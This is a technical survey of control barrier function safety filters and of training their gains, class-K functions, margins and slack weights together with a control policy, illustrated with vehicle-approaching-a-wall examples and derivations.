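# Learning control barrier function parameters end to end together with the policy

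## How a control barrier function keeps a system safe

A control barrier function is a function of a machine's state that engineers use to keep the machine safe, for instance to stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead. The function is positive where the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe region. A program called a safety filter checks each command that the main controller proposes (the nominal control). If the command would make the function fall too fast, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not. Otherwise, the filter passes the command on unchanged.

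A few numbers inside the filter, chiefly its gains, determine how fast is too fast. Engineers used to choose these by hand, but since about 2021 researchers have also set them by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Often they train end to end, so that one training signal adjusts both the filter's numbers and the policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) that proposes the commands. Training can make the filter interfere less, but because the training signal measures performance, the resulting numbers may no longer guarantee safety, which was the reason for using the filter.

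### The barrier constraint

Most of the work concerns systems with control-affine dynamics,

x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state (positions, speeds and so on), x' is its rate of change and u is the control. The term f(x), the drift, is the motion that occurs when u is zero, and g(x) determines how strongly each control pushes on each part of the state. Because u enters only linearly, a limit on the system's motion turns into a linear constraint on u, which a computer can handle quickly.

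A state x is safe exactly when the barrier function h(x) is zero or positive. The aim is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary, provided the gradient of h does not vanish there.

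Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, which makes it awkward for control. A controller that waits for the boundary has to switch abruptly when it gets there, and may chatter back and forth. Earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and required h' ≥ 0 everywhere. Under that rule a car could never close the gap to the vehicle ahead, however large the gap was. The constraint now in general use, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out in full, lies between the two:

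h' ≥ -alpha(h).

Here alpha is a class-K function, meaning a continuous, strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. h may fall quickly when the state is far from the boundary, but only slowly when it is close and not at all when it is on the boundary. The usual choice is linear, alpha(h) = alpha h, where the positive number alpha is the gain. Integrating the constraint then gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(-alpha t), so h may shrink towards zero but never crosses it.

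The guarantee depends on alpha(0) = 0, which turns the constraint at the boundary into h' ≥ 0, Nagumo's condition. If alpha(0) were 0.3 instead, a system on the boundary could meet the constraint while h fell at 0.3 per second, and so leave the safe set. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, worked out exactly which functions can be used. They compared h with the solution of a one-dimensional equation, w' = -mu(w), that starts from w = 0. If h' ≥ -mu(h) both inside the safe set and around it, then h cannot drop below w, so the set is invariant as long as w never turns negative. A function fails this test if mu(0) > 0 and passes if mu(0) < 0. The negative case corresponds to a filter with a safety margin, which pushes the system inward at the boundary. When mu(0) = 0, the result depends on the values of mu just below zero. A strictly increasing function passes because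 it is negative there, which drives w back up.

Safety can fail without the conditions on the gradient and the surroundings of the set. Konda and colleagues give the example h = x³ with x' = -1. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and inside it h' = -3x², which satisfies the constraint with equality for the class-K function alpha(s) = 3s^(2/3). The state still crosses x = 0 and leaves the safe set. The gradient of h vanishes at x = 0, so h' = 0 there even though the state is moving.

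For a control-affine system the derivative of h splits into two parts, h' = L_f h + L_g h u. The first, L_f h, is the gradient of h times f, the change due to drift. The second contains L_g h, the gradient of h times g, which measures how far the control can influence h'. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every safe state some allowed u satisfies

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ -alpha(h).

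### The filter, and a vehicle approaching a wall

The filter picks the control closest to the nominal control u_nom among those that meet the constraint:

minimise ||u - u_nom||² subject to L_f h + L_g h u + alpha(h) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With a single constraint and no bounds on u it needs no solver. Let a = L_f h + L_g h u_nom + alpha(h), the amount by which the nominal control clears the constraint. The tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, gives the solution in closed form:

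- if a ≥ 0, then u = u_nom;
- if a < 0, then u = u_nom - a (L_g h)ᵀ / ||L_g h||².

The constraint divides the space of controls along a flat boundary, with the allowed controls on one side. If the nominal control is on the other side, the filter moves it to the nearest point on the boundary, in the direction of L_g h. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance with a weight matrix, which changes the direction of the correction, so a car's filter could correct more by steering than by braking. Where L_g h = 0, the control has no effect on h', so the constraint must hold whatever the control is, as a valid CBF guarantees.

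Take a vehicle that drives straight at a wall and whose speed towards the wall is the control, so x' = u. Let h be the remaining distance in metres. Then h' = -u, and the constraint h' ≥ -alpha h becomes

u ≤ alpha h.

The filter reduces to u = min(u_nom, alpha h), which caps the speed at alpha h, so the limit falls as the vehicle nears the wall. If the vehicle starts 10 m away and always drives as fast as the filter allows, its distance after t seconds is 10e^(-alpha t) m. After 2 s, it is 3.7 m from the wall with alpha = 0.5 and 0.18 m with alpha = 2, but it never touches the wall with either value.

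The two gains are equally safe here, but they make the vehicle drive differently. If the policy wants a steady 4 m/s, the filter starts to slow the vehicle 8 m from the wall with alpha = 0.5 and 2 m from the wall with alpha = 2. A vehicle that can set its speed at will could hold 4 m/s almost to the wall and stop there. Any earlier slowing is conservatism, the amount by which the filter forbids controls that would have been safe. A larger gain reduces conservatism but requires harder braking, which is a problem for a real vehicle but not for this idealized one. Along the fastest allowed approach, the vehicle decelerates at alpha² h. At 10 m, this is 2.5 m/s² for the smaller gain and 40 m/s² for the larger, which is about four times the acceleration of gravity and more than the brakes of any ordinary car can achieve.

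Ames and colleagues proved in their 2016 paper that on any compact (closed and bounded) forward-invariant set, the constraint h' ≥ -alpha(h) holds for some class-K function alpha, so the constraint need not be conservative. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) calls the constraint sufficient for safety but not necessary, and hence conservative. Both are right, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable alpha exists, possibly a very steep one, while *BarrierNet*'s criticism applies to the particular alpha chosen for the filter. Training is meant to close the gap between the chosen alpha and the best one.

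*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates a similar vehicle with the wall at 1 m, a required safe distance at 3 m and a nominal controller aiming for a point behind the wall. With a gain of 3, the filter did not change the nominal control until the vehicle was 3.6 m along the axis, then took over and let it settle towards the 3 m mark. When the vehicle started at 2 m, inside the forbidden zone, the filter drove it back out. The vehicle recovered because the filter uses an extended class-K function, which is also defined for negative h and takes negative values there. The constraint therefore requires h to rise whenever the state is outside the safe set.

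### When the control acts through acceleration

In a real vehicle, the driver controls acceleration rather than speed, so x' = v and v' = u. The distance to the wall still changes at h' = -v, but this no longer depends on u. L_g h is zero everywhere, so the filter cannot change h' by adjusting u. Differentiating again gives h'' = -u, which does contain the control. The relative degree is the number of times h must be differentiated before the control appears, which is two here. Position constraints in mechanical systems usually have relative degree two, because motors and brakes produce forces, which determine acceleration.

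The remedy is a chain of barrier constraints, which makes h a higher-order CBF. For relative degree two, with gains p1 and p2, the chain is

psi1 = h' + p1 h,

psi2 = psi1' + p2 psi1 = h'' + (p1 + p2)h' + p1 p2 h,

and the filter enforces psi2 ≥ 0. For the vehicle this becomes

u ≤ p1 p2 h - (p1 + p2)v.

The condition psi1 ≥ 0 is the earlier speed limit, v ≤ p1 h. Since the vehicle cannot change its speed instantly, the condition psi2 ≥ 0 makes it brake early enough to stay within that limit. With p1 = p2 = 1, a vehicle 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the same distance and 10 m/s, it is exactly at the speed limit and must brake at 10 m/s².

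*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines such chains for any relative degree and any sufficiently smooth class-K functions. The proof works backwards. If psi2 stays non-negative and psi1 starts non-negative, then psi1 stays non-negative, by the same argument as for a single constraint. If h also starts non-negative, it stays non-negative too.

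The chain therefore protects only the states where both h ≥ 0 and psi1 ≥ 0, which is a smaller set than h ≥ 0 and depends on the gain p1. In the velocity-controlled case, changing the gain affects how the vehicle approaches the boundary but not which states are protected. In a chain, changing p1 also changes the protected set, so a state that was inside before a training step may be outside after it. For example, a vehicle 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s is inside only if p1 is at least 2. Xiao and Belta also point out that no gain can bring some starting states into the set. If h = 0 and h' < 0, psi1 is negative for any value of p1.

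Moon and colleagues show that a vehicle that starts outside the set can crash even with the filter running. They simulated a vehicle under acceleration control, with gains of 4.5 and 0.5 and no limit on braking, and started it toward a wall at 25 m/s from four positions. Only the start at 10 m satisfied psi1 ≥ 0. From 5 m the vehicle hit the wall, although it had started beyond the required distance of 3 m. According to their equations, a vehicle starting at 7 m passes the 3 m mark and turns back at about 2 m. The filter enforced its constraint throughout, but the safety guarantee did not cover these two starts because psi1 was negative.

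### The invariance theorem and its premises

For a barrier function of relative degree m, the chain runs from psi0 = h through psi_i = psi_(i-1)' + p_i psi_(i-1) up to psi_m, with every gain p_i positive. The theorem that makes the filter trustworthy can then be put as follows. Suppose that

1. f and g describe the system exactly;
2. the system starts inside every set of the chain, so that psi0, ..., psi_(m-1) are all zero or positive;
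3. at every state in the intersection of those sets, some allowed control makes psi_m ≥ 0;
4. the controller that selects such a control is Lipschitz continuous;
5. the constraint holds at every instant, in continuous time.

Then the intersection of the sets is forward invariant, and in particular h never becomes negative.

The safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy because the filter uses the model to compute L_f h and L_g h. If the model is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong inequality. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how far the guarantee withstands such errors.

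The third premise is feasibility. Limits on acceleration or steering can leave no control that meets the constraint, but Wang and colleagues note that feasibility can fail even without such limits. On a compact safe set, h has a maximum where its gradient is zero, so the control drops out of the constraint. For example, if the acceleration-controlled vehicle is between walls at -1 and +1 and h = 1 - x², then psi2 at the midpoint is p1 p2 - 2v², which does not depend on u. If v² exceeds p1 p2/2 there, no control satisfies the constraint, even though h and psi1 are both well above zero.

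A controller is Lipschitz continuous if a small change in state changes the control by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This premise ensures that the equation of motion has a single solution. A QP does not always yield such a controller, but according to Chen and colleagues, the filter is locally Lipschitz if at every safe state some control satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. The theorem is also stated for continuous time, whereas a computer updates the control only at intervals and holds it constant in between, so a real filter checks the inequality only at the sampled moments.

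The theorem applies to any positive gains for which its premises hold, so the gains can be trained. But training can violate the second premise if it produces a gain that moves the sets of the chain, or the third if it produces a gain that requires harder braking.

### From hand-tuned filters to trained ones

Ames and co-authors introduced the modern form of the method in a 2014 conference paper, at first with a barrier that grows to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h. Their longer 2017 journal paper added the version that vanishes at the boundary, which is now standard. They demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The designer chose the class-K function and its gain. When Xiao and Belta tried square-root, linear and quadratic functions on a cruise-control problem, the results depended heavily on which one they used. They also multiplied the class-K functions by adjustable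 penalties to ease conflicts with the control limits.

The tool for automating that choice came from machine learning. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) built a neural network layer whose output is the solution of a QP. They trained it by differentiating the equations that hold at the optimum (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions), which gives the gradient of a loss with respect to every coefficient in the QP. The gradient takes little extra computation because the solver has already done most of it. Their network learned the rules of 4-by-4 Sudoku from examples alone.

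A safety filter is a quadratic program (QP), so it can be built into a neural network as a differentiable layer. Pereira and colleagues did this in 2020 with fixed parameters. In 2021, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues made the gains trainable in BarrierNet, where a neural network computes them from the system's observations. Chen and colleagues now train the gain, weight matrix and nominal controller together for a linear system, and constrain the gain to stay positive at every step.

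## Which parts of the filter can be trained

Besides its gain, a safety filter has several other parts that gradient descent can adjust. With all of them written out, the filter for a single constraint is

minimise (u - u_nom)ᵀ H (u - u_nom) + w s²

subject to L_f h + L_g h u + alpha(h) ≥ d - s and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

H is the cost matrix, which weights corrections to the different controls. The margin d tightens the barrier constraint by a constant amount. The slack s loosens it and is penalized with weight w. In the basic filter, H is the identity matrix and d and s are zero.

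The nominal control u_nom and the matrix H appear only in the objective. They affect only which of the allowed controls the filter picks, so training them badly makes the machine perform badly but doesn't make it unsafe. The class-K function, the margin and the barrier function shape the constraint, and the slack weight determines how strictly the filter enforces it. Errors in any of these can void the safety guarantee. The limits u_min and u_max describe the actuators, so they stay fixed during training.

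### The nominal control and the cost matrix

A network that outputs u_nom needs no special final layer, because u_nom can take any value. If the premises of the invariance theorem hold, the filter keeps the system's state inside the safe set even when the policy is untrained. The network only has to be Lipschitz continuous, as networks with the usual activation functions are.

H has to be positive definite, meaning the cost rises in every direction away from u_nom. Otherwise the QP may have many solutions or none. For two controls, with a and c on the diagonal of H and b off it, the conditions are a > 0 and ac - b² > 0. Chen and colleagues impose inequalities of this kind on the inverse of H throughout training, since the formula for the corrected control contains only the inverse. Alternatively, a network can output a triangular matrix L, from which the program computes H = LLᵀ + εI, where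 ε is a small positive number that makes H positive definite for any L. Raising one control's diagonal entry in H makes the filter correct that control less and the others more.

### What a larger gain allows

With a single constraint, raising the gain moves the flat boundary between allowed and forbidden controls outward by a distance proportional to h, so the filter allows more controls. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the gain has no effect, so every positive gain is valid. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the allowed side with the set of controls the actuators can deliver. If the gain is large enough, the allowed side contains that whole set and the barrier constraint has no effect. If the gain is too small, the two may not overlap, in which case the QP has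 no solution.

In a chain of constraints, a larger gain can also make the constraint on the control stricter. A vehicle approaching a wall at distance h and speed v must keep its acceleration u toward the wall at or below p1 p2 h - (p1 + p2)v. At 10 m and 8 m/s, with p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.5, it must brake at 7 m/s² or more. Raising only p1 to 2 increases this minimum to 10 m/s², while raising only p2 to 2 reduces it to 4 m/s². The last gain in a chain multiplies a quantity that is never negative inside the protected set (here psi1), so raising it never makes the constraint stricter there. Raising p1 enlarges the protected set but requires harder braking at some states inside it.

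### BarrierNet

BarrierNet is a QP that serves as the last layer of a neural network. The layers before it receive an observation z, such as the location and speed of an obstacle, and output the numbers that the QP needs. Xiao and colleagues write the cost as

½ uᵀ H(z) u + F(z)ᵀ u.

If F = -H u_nom, this has the same minimum as the squared distance to u_nom, so a network that outputs H and F also determines the nominal control. In the paper's experiments, H was simply the identity. The gains enter the chain as

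psi_i = psi_(i-1)' + p_i(z) alpha_i(psi_(i-1)).

The designer chooses the class-K functions alpha_i, and the network outputs the multipliers p_i(z), which the paper calls penalty functions. Training can therefore scale each class-K function but not change its shape.

In the paper's traffic-merging example, each car has to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed v, plus a constant. With the constant set to zero, h is the gap minus 1.8v. Because h contains the speed, its relative degree is one, and the acceleration must satisfy

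1.8u ≤ v_p - v + p1(z)h,

where v_p is the speed of the car ahead. A network with two hidden layers receives the positions and speeds of both cars and outputs p1 and the nominal acceleration. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 46 m behind one at 15 m/s, so that h = 10. With p1 = 0.1 it must brake at 2.2 m/s², with p1 = 0.5 it may hold its speed, and with p1 = 1 it may accelerate at up to 2.8 m/s².

Each gain must be positive and Lipschitz continuous in z. Xiao and colleagues suggest a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, for the layer that outputs the gains. A sigmoid maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, so it keeps the gains positive, and multiplying it by 4, for example, allows gains of up to 4. In a chain, the constraint also includes the rate at which p1(z) changes.

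BarrierNet grew out of a method that involved no training. In *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020) let the gains vary over time, because a gain that suits a car's brakes on a dry road can leave the QP without a solution on a wet one. They gave each gain except the last its own equation of motion, in the simplest case p1' = ν, where ν is an extra control that the QP chooses along with u. A second barrier constraint keeps the gain from becoming negative, and another constraint steers it towards a preferred value. The last gain needs no equation because the chain never differentiates it, so the QP can choose it directly.

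This lets the filter change its gains when the actuator limits require it, but the designer has to devise suitable gain dynamics for each new problem. BarrierNet replaces the gain dynamics with a network, but the network computes the gains before the QP starts, so the QP cannot change a gain that makes it infeasible.

BarrierNet requires the control to enter the dynamics linearly, which rules out, for example, a car model that contains the tangent of the steering angle. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) solves this by adding one more link to the chain. The constraint is then linear in the rate of change of the control, and the QP solves for that rate. The paper trains only the gain of the added link. The sets of a chain do not depend on its last gain, so this training, unlike training p1 in BarrierNet,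 cannot move the protected set.

### One set of gains per run

In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions for Generalization to Novel Environments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network, the alpha-net, that takes a description of the environment and the starting state x0 and outputs one set of gains, which stays constant for the whole run. In their simulations, the environment is an elliptical obstacle described by five numbers for its centre, size and orientation. The nominal controller is fixed, so training adjusts only the filter. Ma and colleagues train the gains because gains tuned by hand for one obstacle produced a long detour around another.

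With linear class-K functions and relative degree two, the constraint has the form h'' + k1 h' + k0 h ≥ 0, where k1 = p1 + p2 and k0 = p1 p2. The alpha-net outputs the gains p1 and p2, and the program computes k0 and k1 from them. If the network output k0 and k1 directly, keeping them positive would not be enough. For example, no real gains give k0 = k1 = 1, and with these values h oscillates around zero when the constraint holds with equality.

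The gains must also be high enough for the starting state to lie inside every set of the chain. If psi_(i-1) is positive at x0, then psi_i is zero or positive there exactly when

p_i ≥ -psi_(i-1)'(x0) / psi_(i-1)(x0).

Let the floor b_i be this ratio or a small positive constant, whichever is larger. If n_i is the raw output of the network, the alpha-net computes

p_i = ReLU(n_i - b_i) + b_i.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero, so the gain p_i is the larger of the raw output n_i and the floor b_i. For a vehicle that starts 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s, b_1 is 2. A raw output of 1.3 becomes a gain of 2, and a raw output of 3.5 stays the same. The floors have to be computed in order because psi1 depends on p1. For the last gain, the ratio contains the control, so the starting state alone does not determine it. The inequality for that gain is the constraint that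 the filter already enforces.

The floor puts the starting state inside the protected set, but it does not ensure that the actuators can meet the constraint. With p1 = 2, the vehicle in the example starts on the edge of the set, and the filter requires braking at 40 m/s² whatever p2 is, although 20 m/s² would be enough to stop within 10 m.

The two designs also differ in how they handle several obstacles. In BarrierNet, the designer fixes the number of safety constraints before training. Xiao and colleagues suggest including more constraints than needed and enabling only those that apply. The alpha-net deals with one obstacle at a time, so Ma and colleagues run the same trained network once per obstacle and add a constraint for each. The floors do not guarantee that there is a control that meets all these constraints at once.

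### Learning the whole class-K function

A gain only scales a class-K function that the designer has chosen. *On the Optimality, Stability, and Feasibility of Control Barrier Functions* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) replaces that function with a small neural network and trains it together with the policy. The network takes the value of h and outputs the rate at which h may fall.

Two devices make the network a class-K function. The first is to keep all weights non-negative, by using the absolute value or the exponential of the trained numbers. Each unit then adds up increasing functions of h and applies an activation function that is itself increasing, so the output cannot fall as h rises. The biases only shift the inputs of the units and may take any sign. The second device is to subtract the network's value at zero. If N is the raw network, the filter uses

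alpha(h) = N(h) - N(0),

which is zero at h = 0. For example, N(h) = 0.5 + 2 ReLU(h) + 3 ReLU(h - 1) gives a function that rises with slope 2 up to h = 1 and with slope 5 beyond it.

Non-negative weights ensure only that the function never decreases, whereas a class-K function has to increase everywhere. The function in the example is flat for negative h. The safe set is still invariant, but if a gust of wind pushes the machine out of it, the filter does not drive the machine back in. Exponentiating the weights and using a strictly increasing activation function avoids this, as does adding a small positive multiple of h to the output.

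Chriat and Sun found that the functions they trained for a simple car model were piecewise linear and curved upward like a quadratic. The linear pieces suggest ReLU units. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, because sums and compositions of increasing convex functions are convex. It could not have learned a square-root function, even if that had worked better. The architecture in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) is built for monotone functions of several variables and takes the minimum of several networks with non-negative weights. Taking the minimum also allows downward bends, and the architecture can approximate any monotone function.

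### Decay rates in discrete time

Some designers write the barrier constraint directly for the time steps of the computer:

h(x_(t+1)) ≥ (1 - gamma)h(x_t).

The decay rate gamma is the largest fraction by which h may fall in one step, so after k steps h is at least (1 - gamma)^k times its initial value. A continuous-time gain alpha corresponds to gamma = 1 - e^(-alpha Δt) for steps of length Δt. With steps of 0.2 s, a gain of 2 gives gamma = 0.33.

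Raising gamma allows more actions, as raising a gain does with a single constraint, but gamma must not exceed 1. At gamma = 1, the constraint requires only that the next state be safe. At gamma = 1.2, it would allow a vehicle 10 m from a wall to be 2 m past it one step later.

*Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) uses a sigmoid to keep the decay rates in range. The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first control and then plans again. At each planned step, a network receives the predicted state, the values of the barrier functions and information about the surroundings, and outputs one decay rate per obstacle. The network sets these rates without using those from the previous step, so they can swing widely. A second version therefore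 uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

In an example from Dzhumageldyev's master's thesis (2025) that plans eight steps ahead, a path with gamma = 0.9 runs along the edge of a round obstacle, while a path with gamma = 0.1 stays well away from it.

### Rates that the filter chooses itself

Zeng and colleagues proposed letting the QP choose the rate at every moment. Their optimal-decay filter multiplies the class-K function by a variable ω and adds a price for moving ω away from a reference rate ω_ref:

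minimise ½||u - u_nom||² + ½P(ω - ω_ref)² subject to L_f h + L_g h u ≥ -ω alpha(h).

Suppose a vehicle that controls its speed directly is 4 m from a wall, with a nominal speed of 4 m/s, alpha(h) = h and a reference rate of 0.5. An ordinary filter with a gain of 0.5 would slow it to 2 m/s. With a penalty weight P of 16, the optimal-decay filter raises ω to 0.75 and slows the vehicle to 3 m/s. A larger P keeps ω closer to the reference rate, and the filter approaches the ordinary one as P goes to infinity.

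At the edge of the safe set, alpha(h) is zero, so no value of ω can loosen the constraint there. Strictly inside the set, a large enough ω can loosen it as much as necessary. Zeng and colleagues used this to prove that the QP has a solution at every state strictly inside the safe set, even with actuator limits. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves out the boundary, where safety also requires a solution. For systems without actuator limits, it shows that the filter is feasible throughout the safe set, Lipschitz continuous and safe if the drift makes h rise at every boundary state where the control has no effect on h.

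Dzhumageldyev and colleagues train a separate pair of parameters, ω_ref and P, for each obstacle at each planned step, so a plan of ten steps around three obstacles has 60 trainable numbers. P must be positive. The optimization keeps the decay rate ω above 0 and at most 1, even if the reference rate ω_ref is badly trained.

### Margins and slack weights

A margin d requires h' to exceed -alpha(h) by at least d. Raising d shrinks the set of allowed controls even where h = 0, where changing the gain has no effect. For the vehicle that controls its speed, the constraint becomes u ≤ alpha h - d. With a gain of 0.5 and d = 0.5, the vehicle stops 1 m before the wall. With d = -0.5, the filter would let it continue to 1 m beyond the wall, so d cannot be negative.

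Zero is a safe lower limit for the margin only if the model is exact. If h can fall faster than the model predicts by up to e, the margin must be at least e. A network can meet this limit by outputting e plus a positive number, for example from the softplus function ln(1 + exp(x)), a smooth version of ReLU. Measurements of the system can reduce e. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2023) first guards against every possible value of the unknown model parameters, then relaxes the filter as recorded data narrows the possibilities. This adjustment depends on the uncertainty in the model, whereas a task loss would favor a smaller margin whether or not the model had improved.

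Slack lets the filter break the constraint when no control can satisfy it. Raising the slack weight w penalizes violations more heavily but does not prevent them. Suppose the same vehicle is at the wall, with h = 0 and a nominal speed of 4 m/s. The optimal-decay filter would stop it, but a slack filter that minimizes (u - 4)² + w s² lets it drive into the wall at 4/(1 + w) m/s, which is 0.04 m/s for w = 99 and positive for every finite w.

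If the penalty is w s instead, the speed is exactly zero once w reaches 8. A linear penalty can thus keep the slack at zero wherever the constraint can be met, provided that w is high enough for that state. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues use a linear penalty. Ma and colleagues in effect do too, since their filter loosens the constraint by δ² and the penalty is proportional to δ². They use the slack only in training, with a fixed weight, so that an unsolvable QP does not interrupt it. They also add the slack to the training loss, because gradient descent might otherwise find gains that rely on it.

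Some slack weights can be trained without affecting safety. Dzhumageldyev's thesis describes a method by Sabouni and colleagues (2024) in which the policy outputs a non-negative slack weight along with the gains. The slack loosens a constraint that steers the system towards its goal, while the barrier constraint stays strict, so a poorly trained weight reduces performance but not safety.

### Trainable barrier functions

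Training h, unlike training a gain, can move the boundary of the set h ≥ 0. Chen and colleagues keep h fixed during training, and their general formulation allows a trainable h only if it is positive on the same states as the original. One way to meet that condition is to multiply h by a positive function q(x). With a linear class-K function, the constraint then becomes h' ≥ -(alpha + q'/q)h, so reshaping h this way is much like making the gain depend on the state.

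Other methods learn the safe set too, usually because the designer cannot write it down. The filters in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) work from camera images and represent the safety requirement with a classifier trained on labelled examples. The sign of the classifier's output indicates whether a state is a failure. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) fits a barrier function and its safe set together, from samples of how the system moves in one time step. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) start from a handmade barrier function that covers only part of the true safe set, and train a network to output the difference between it and a less conservative one. A model predictive controller keeps the system safe during training, when the learned controller may be unsafe.

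A barrier function is valid only if every state with h ≥ 0 is safe and has an allowed control that satisfies the constraint. The safety bounds in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise apply to the physical safe set provided that the learned set lies inside it and contains the starting state. A sigmoid or a ReLU floor can keep a gain in range, but no such output layer can enforce these conditions for a general network. Dzhumageldyev's thesis notes that a training loss of zero is not enough either, because the loss covers only the sampled states. A learned barrier function therefore needs a separate check.

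| Parameter | Effect of raising it | Legal range | How to stay in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal control u_nom | Moves the filter's target; the allowed controls stay the same | Any value | Ordinary output layer |
| Cost matrix H | Shifts the correction to controls with lower weights; the allowed controls stay the same | Positive definite | H = LLᵀ + εI, or inequalities during training |
| Gain, single constraint | Allows more, except at h = 0 | Above 0 | Scaled sigmoid |
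| Gains in a chain | The last gain allows more; earlier ones enlarge the protected set but can demand harder braking | Above 0, and high enough for the starting state to lie in every set | ReLU floor computed from the starting state |
| Neural class-K function | A higher curve allows more at that value of h | Strictly increasing, zero at zero | Positive weights, strictly increasing activations, subtraction of N(0) |
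| Decay rate gamma | Allows more | Above 0, at most 1 | Sigmoid |
| Reference rate ω_ref | Allows more | As for a gain or decay rate | Bounds on ω inside the optimization |
| Penalty weight P | Holds ω closer to ω_ref | Above 0 | Exponential or softplus |
| Margin d | Allows less, even at h = 0 | At least the model error e | e plus softplus |
| Slack weight w | Makes violations more expensive | Above 0, but a positive value alone gives no guarantee | Exponential or softplus; remove the slack after training |
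| Barrier function h | Raising h where it is negative can add states to the safe set | Positive or zero only on safe states, with an allowed control at each | Separate check after training |

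## How a training signal reaches the filter's parameters

Gradient descent updates a parameter using the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. A gain affects the loss only through the corrected control, so its training signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to the control, multiplied by the derivative of the control with respect to the gain. The closed-form filter gives the derivative of the control with respect to the gain exactly.

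### How the corrected control depends on the gain

When the nominal control violates a single constraint, the filter adds the correction -a (L_g h)ᵀ / ||L_g h||². With a linear class-K function, the gain appears only inside a = L_f h + L_g h u_nom + alpha h, which rises by h for each unit of alpha. Differentiating the corrected control gives

- ∂u/∂alpha = 0 if a > 0;
- ∂u/∂alpha = -h (L_g h)ᵀ / ||L_g h||² if a < 0.

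At a = 0 the slope jumps between its two values, and training software uses one of them. A small change in the gain has no effect while the filter passes commands on unchanged, but has an effect proportional to h when the filter intervenes.

For the vehicle that drives toward a wall and controls its own speed, L_g h = -1, so the sensitivity is h. If the policy outputs 4 m/s and the gain is 0.5, raising the gain to 0.6 leaves the speed at 4 m/s when the vehicle is 10 m from the wall. The same change raises the speed from 3 to 3.6 m/s at 6 m, from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s at 1 m, and from 0.05 to 0.06 m/s at 10 cm.

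The loss gradient shrinks in the same way as the vehicle nears the wall. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the vehicle's speed and a target speed. If the vehicle is 1 m/s too slow, the gradient with respect to the gain is -12 at 6 m from the wall and -1 at 0.5 m.

The gain receives a gradient only in states where the filter intervenes, and that gradient is small near the boundary of the safe set. If the initial gain is so large that the filter never intervenes, the gradient is zero everywhere and the gain never changes. A network that computes gains from observations also learns only from states where the filter intervenes, and it must extrapolate to the rest. Xiao and colleagues advise against sampling training data at the boundary because errors between time steps matter most there. Omitting those samples has almost no effect on learning the gain, because their gradients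 are small.

With a margin d, the vehicle's speed limit is alpha h - d. Unlike its sensitivity to the gain alpha, the limit's sensitivity to d is -1 at every distance, including at the wall. Training data from close to the boundary would therefore move the margin much more than the gain.

In a chain of constraints, the training signal for the last gain, p2, fades at a different place. When the control is acceleration, its limit is p1 p2 h - (p1 + p2)v. The derivative of this limit with respect to p2 is p1 h - v, which is psi1. If the vehicle is fast, this can be zero far from the wall. The derivative with respect to p1 is p2 h - v, which can have either sign.

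A QP with several constraints has no such short formula, so BarrierNet gets the same information by differentiating the optimality conditions, as OptNet does. These conditions assign each constraint a multiplier, which is zero if the constraint does not affect the solution.

### Four routes from the loss to the gains

Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the other factor, the dependence of the loss on the control.

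The simplest method is to imitate an expert one step at a time. Xiao and colleagues record states together with the expert's controls, run the network and the filter once at each recorded state, and penalize the difference between the corrected control u and the expert's. The loss depends directly on u, so training needs no simulation, but it does need an expert, which can be slow. In BarrierNet's traffic-merging example, the optimal controller took 30 s to compute its answer, while the trained network took less than 0.01 s.

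Dzhumageldyev and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how good the expert is. Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) object in *Reinforcement Learning-based Receding Horizon Control using Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that imitation does badly in states unlike the recorded ones. A slightly wrong control takes the vehicle to a state the expert never visited, where the next control is likely to be worse, and the accumulated error can grow with the square of the length of the run.

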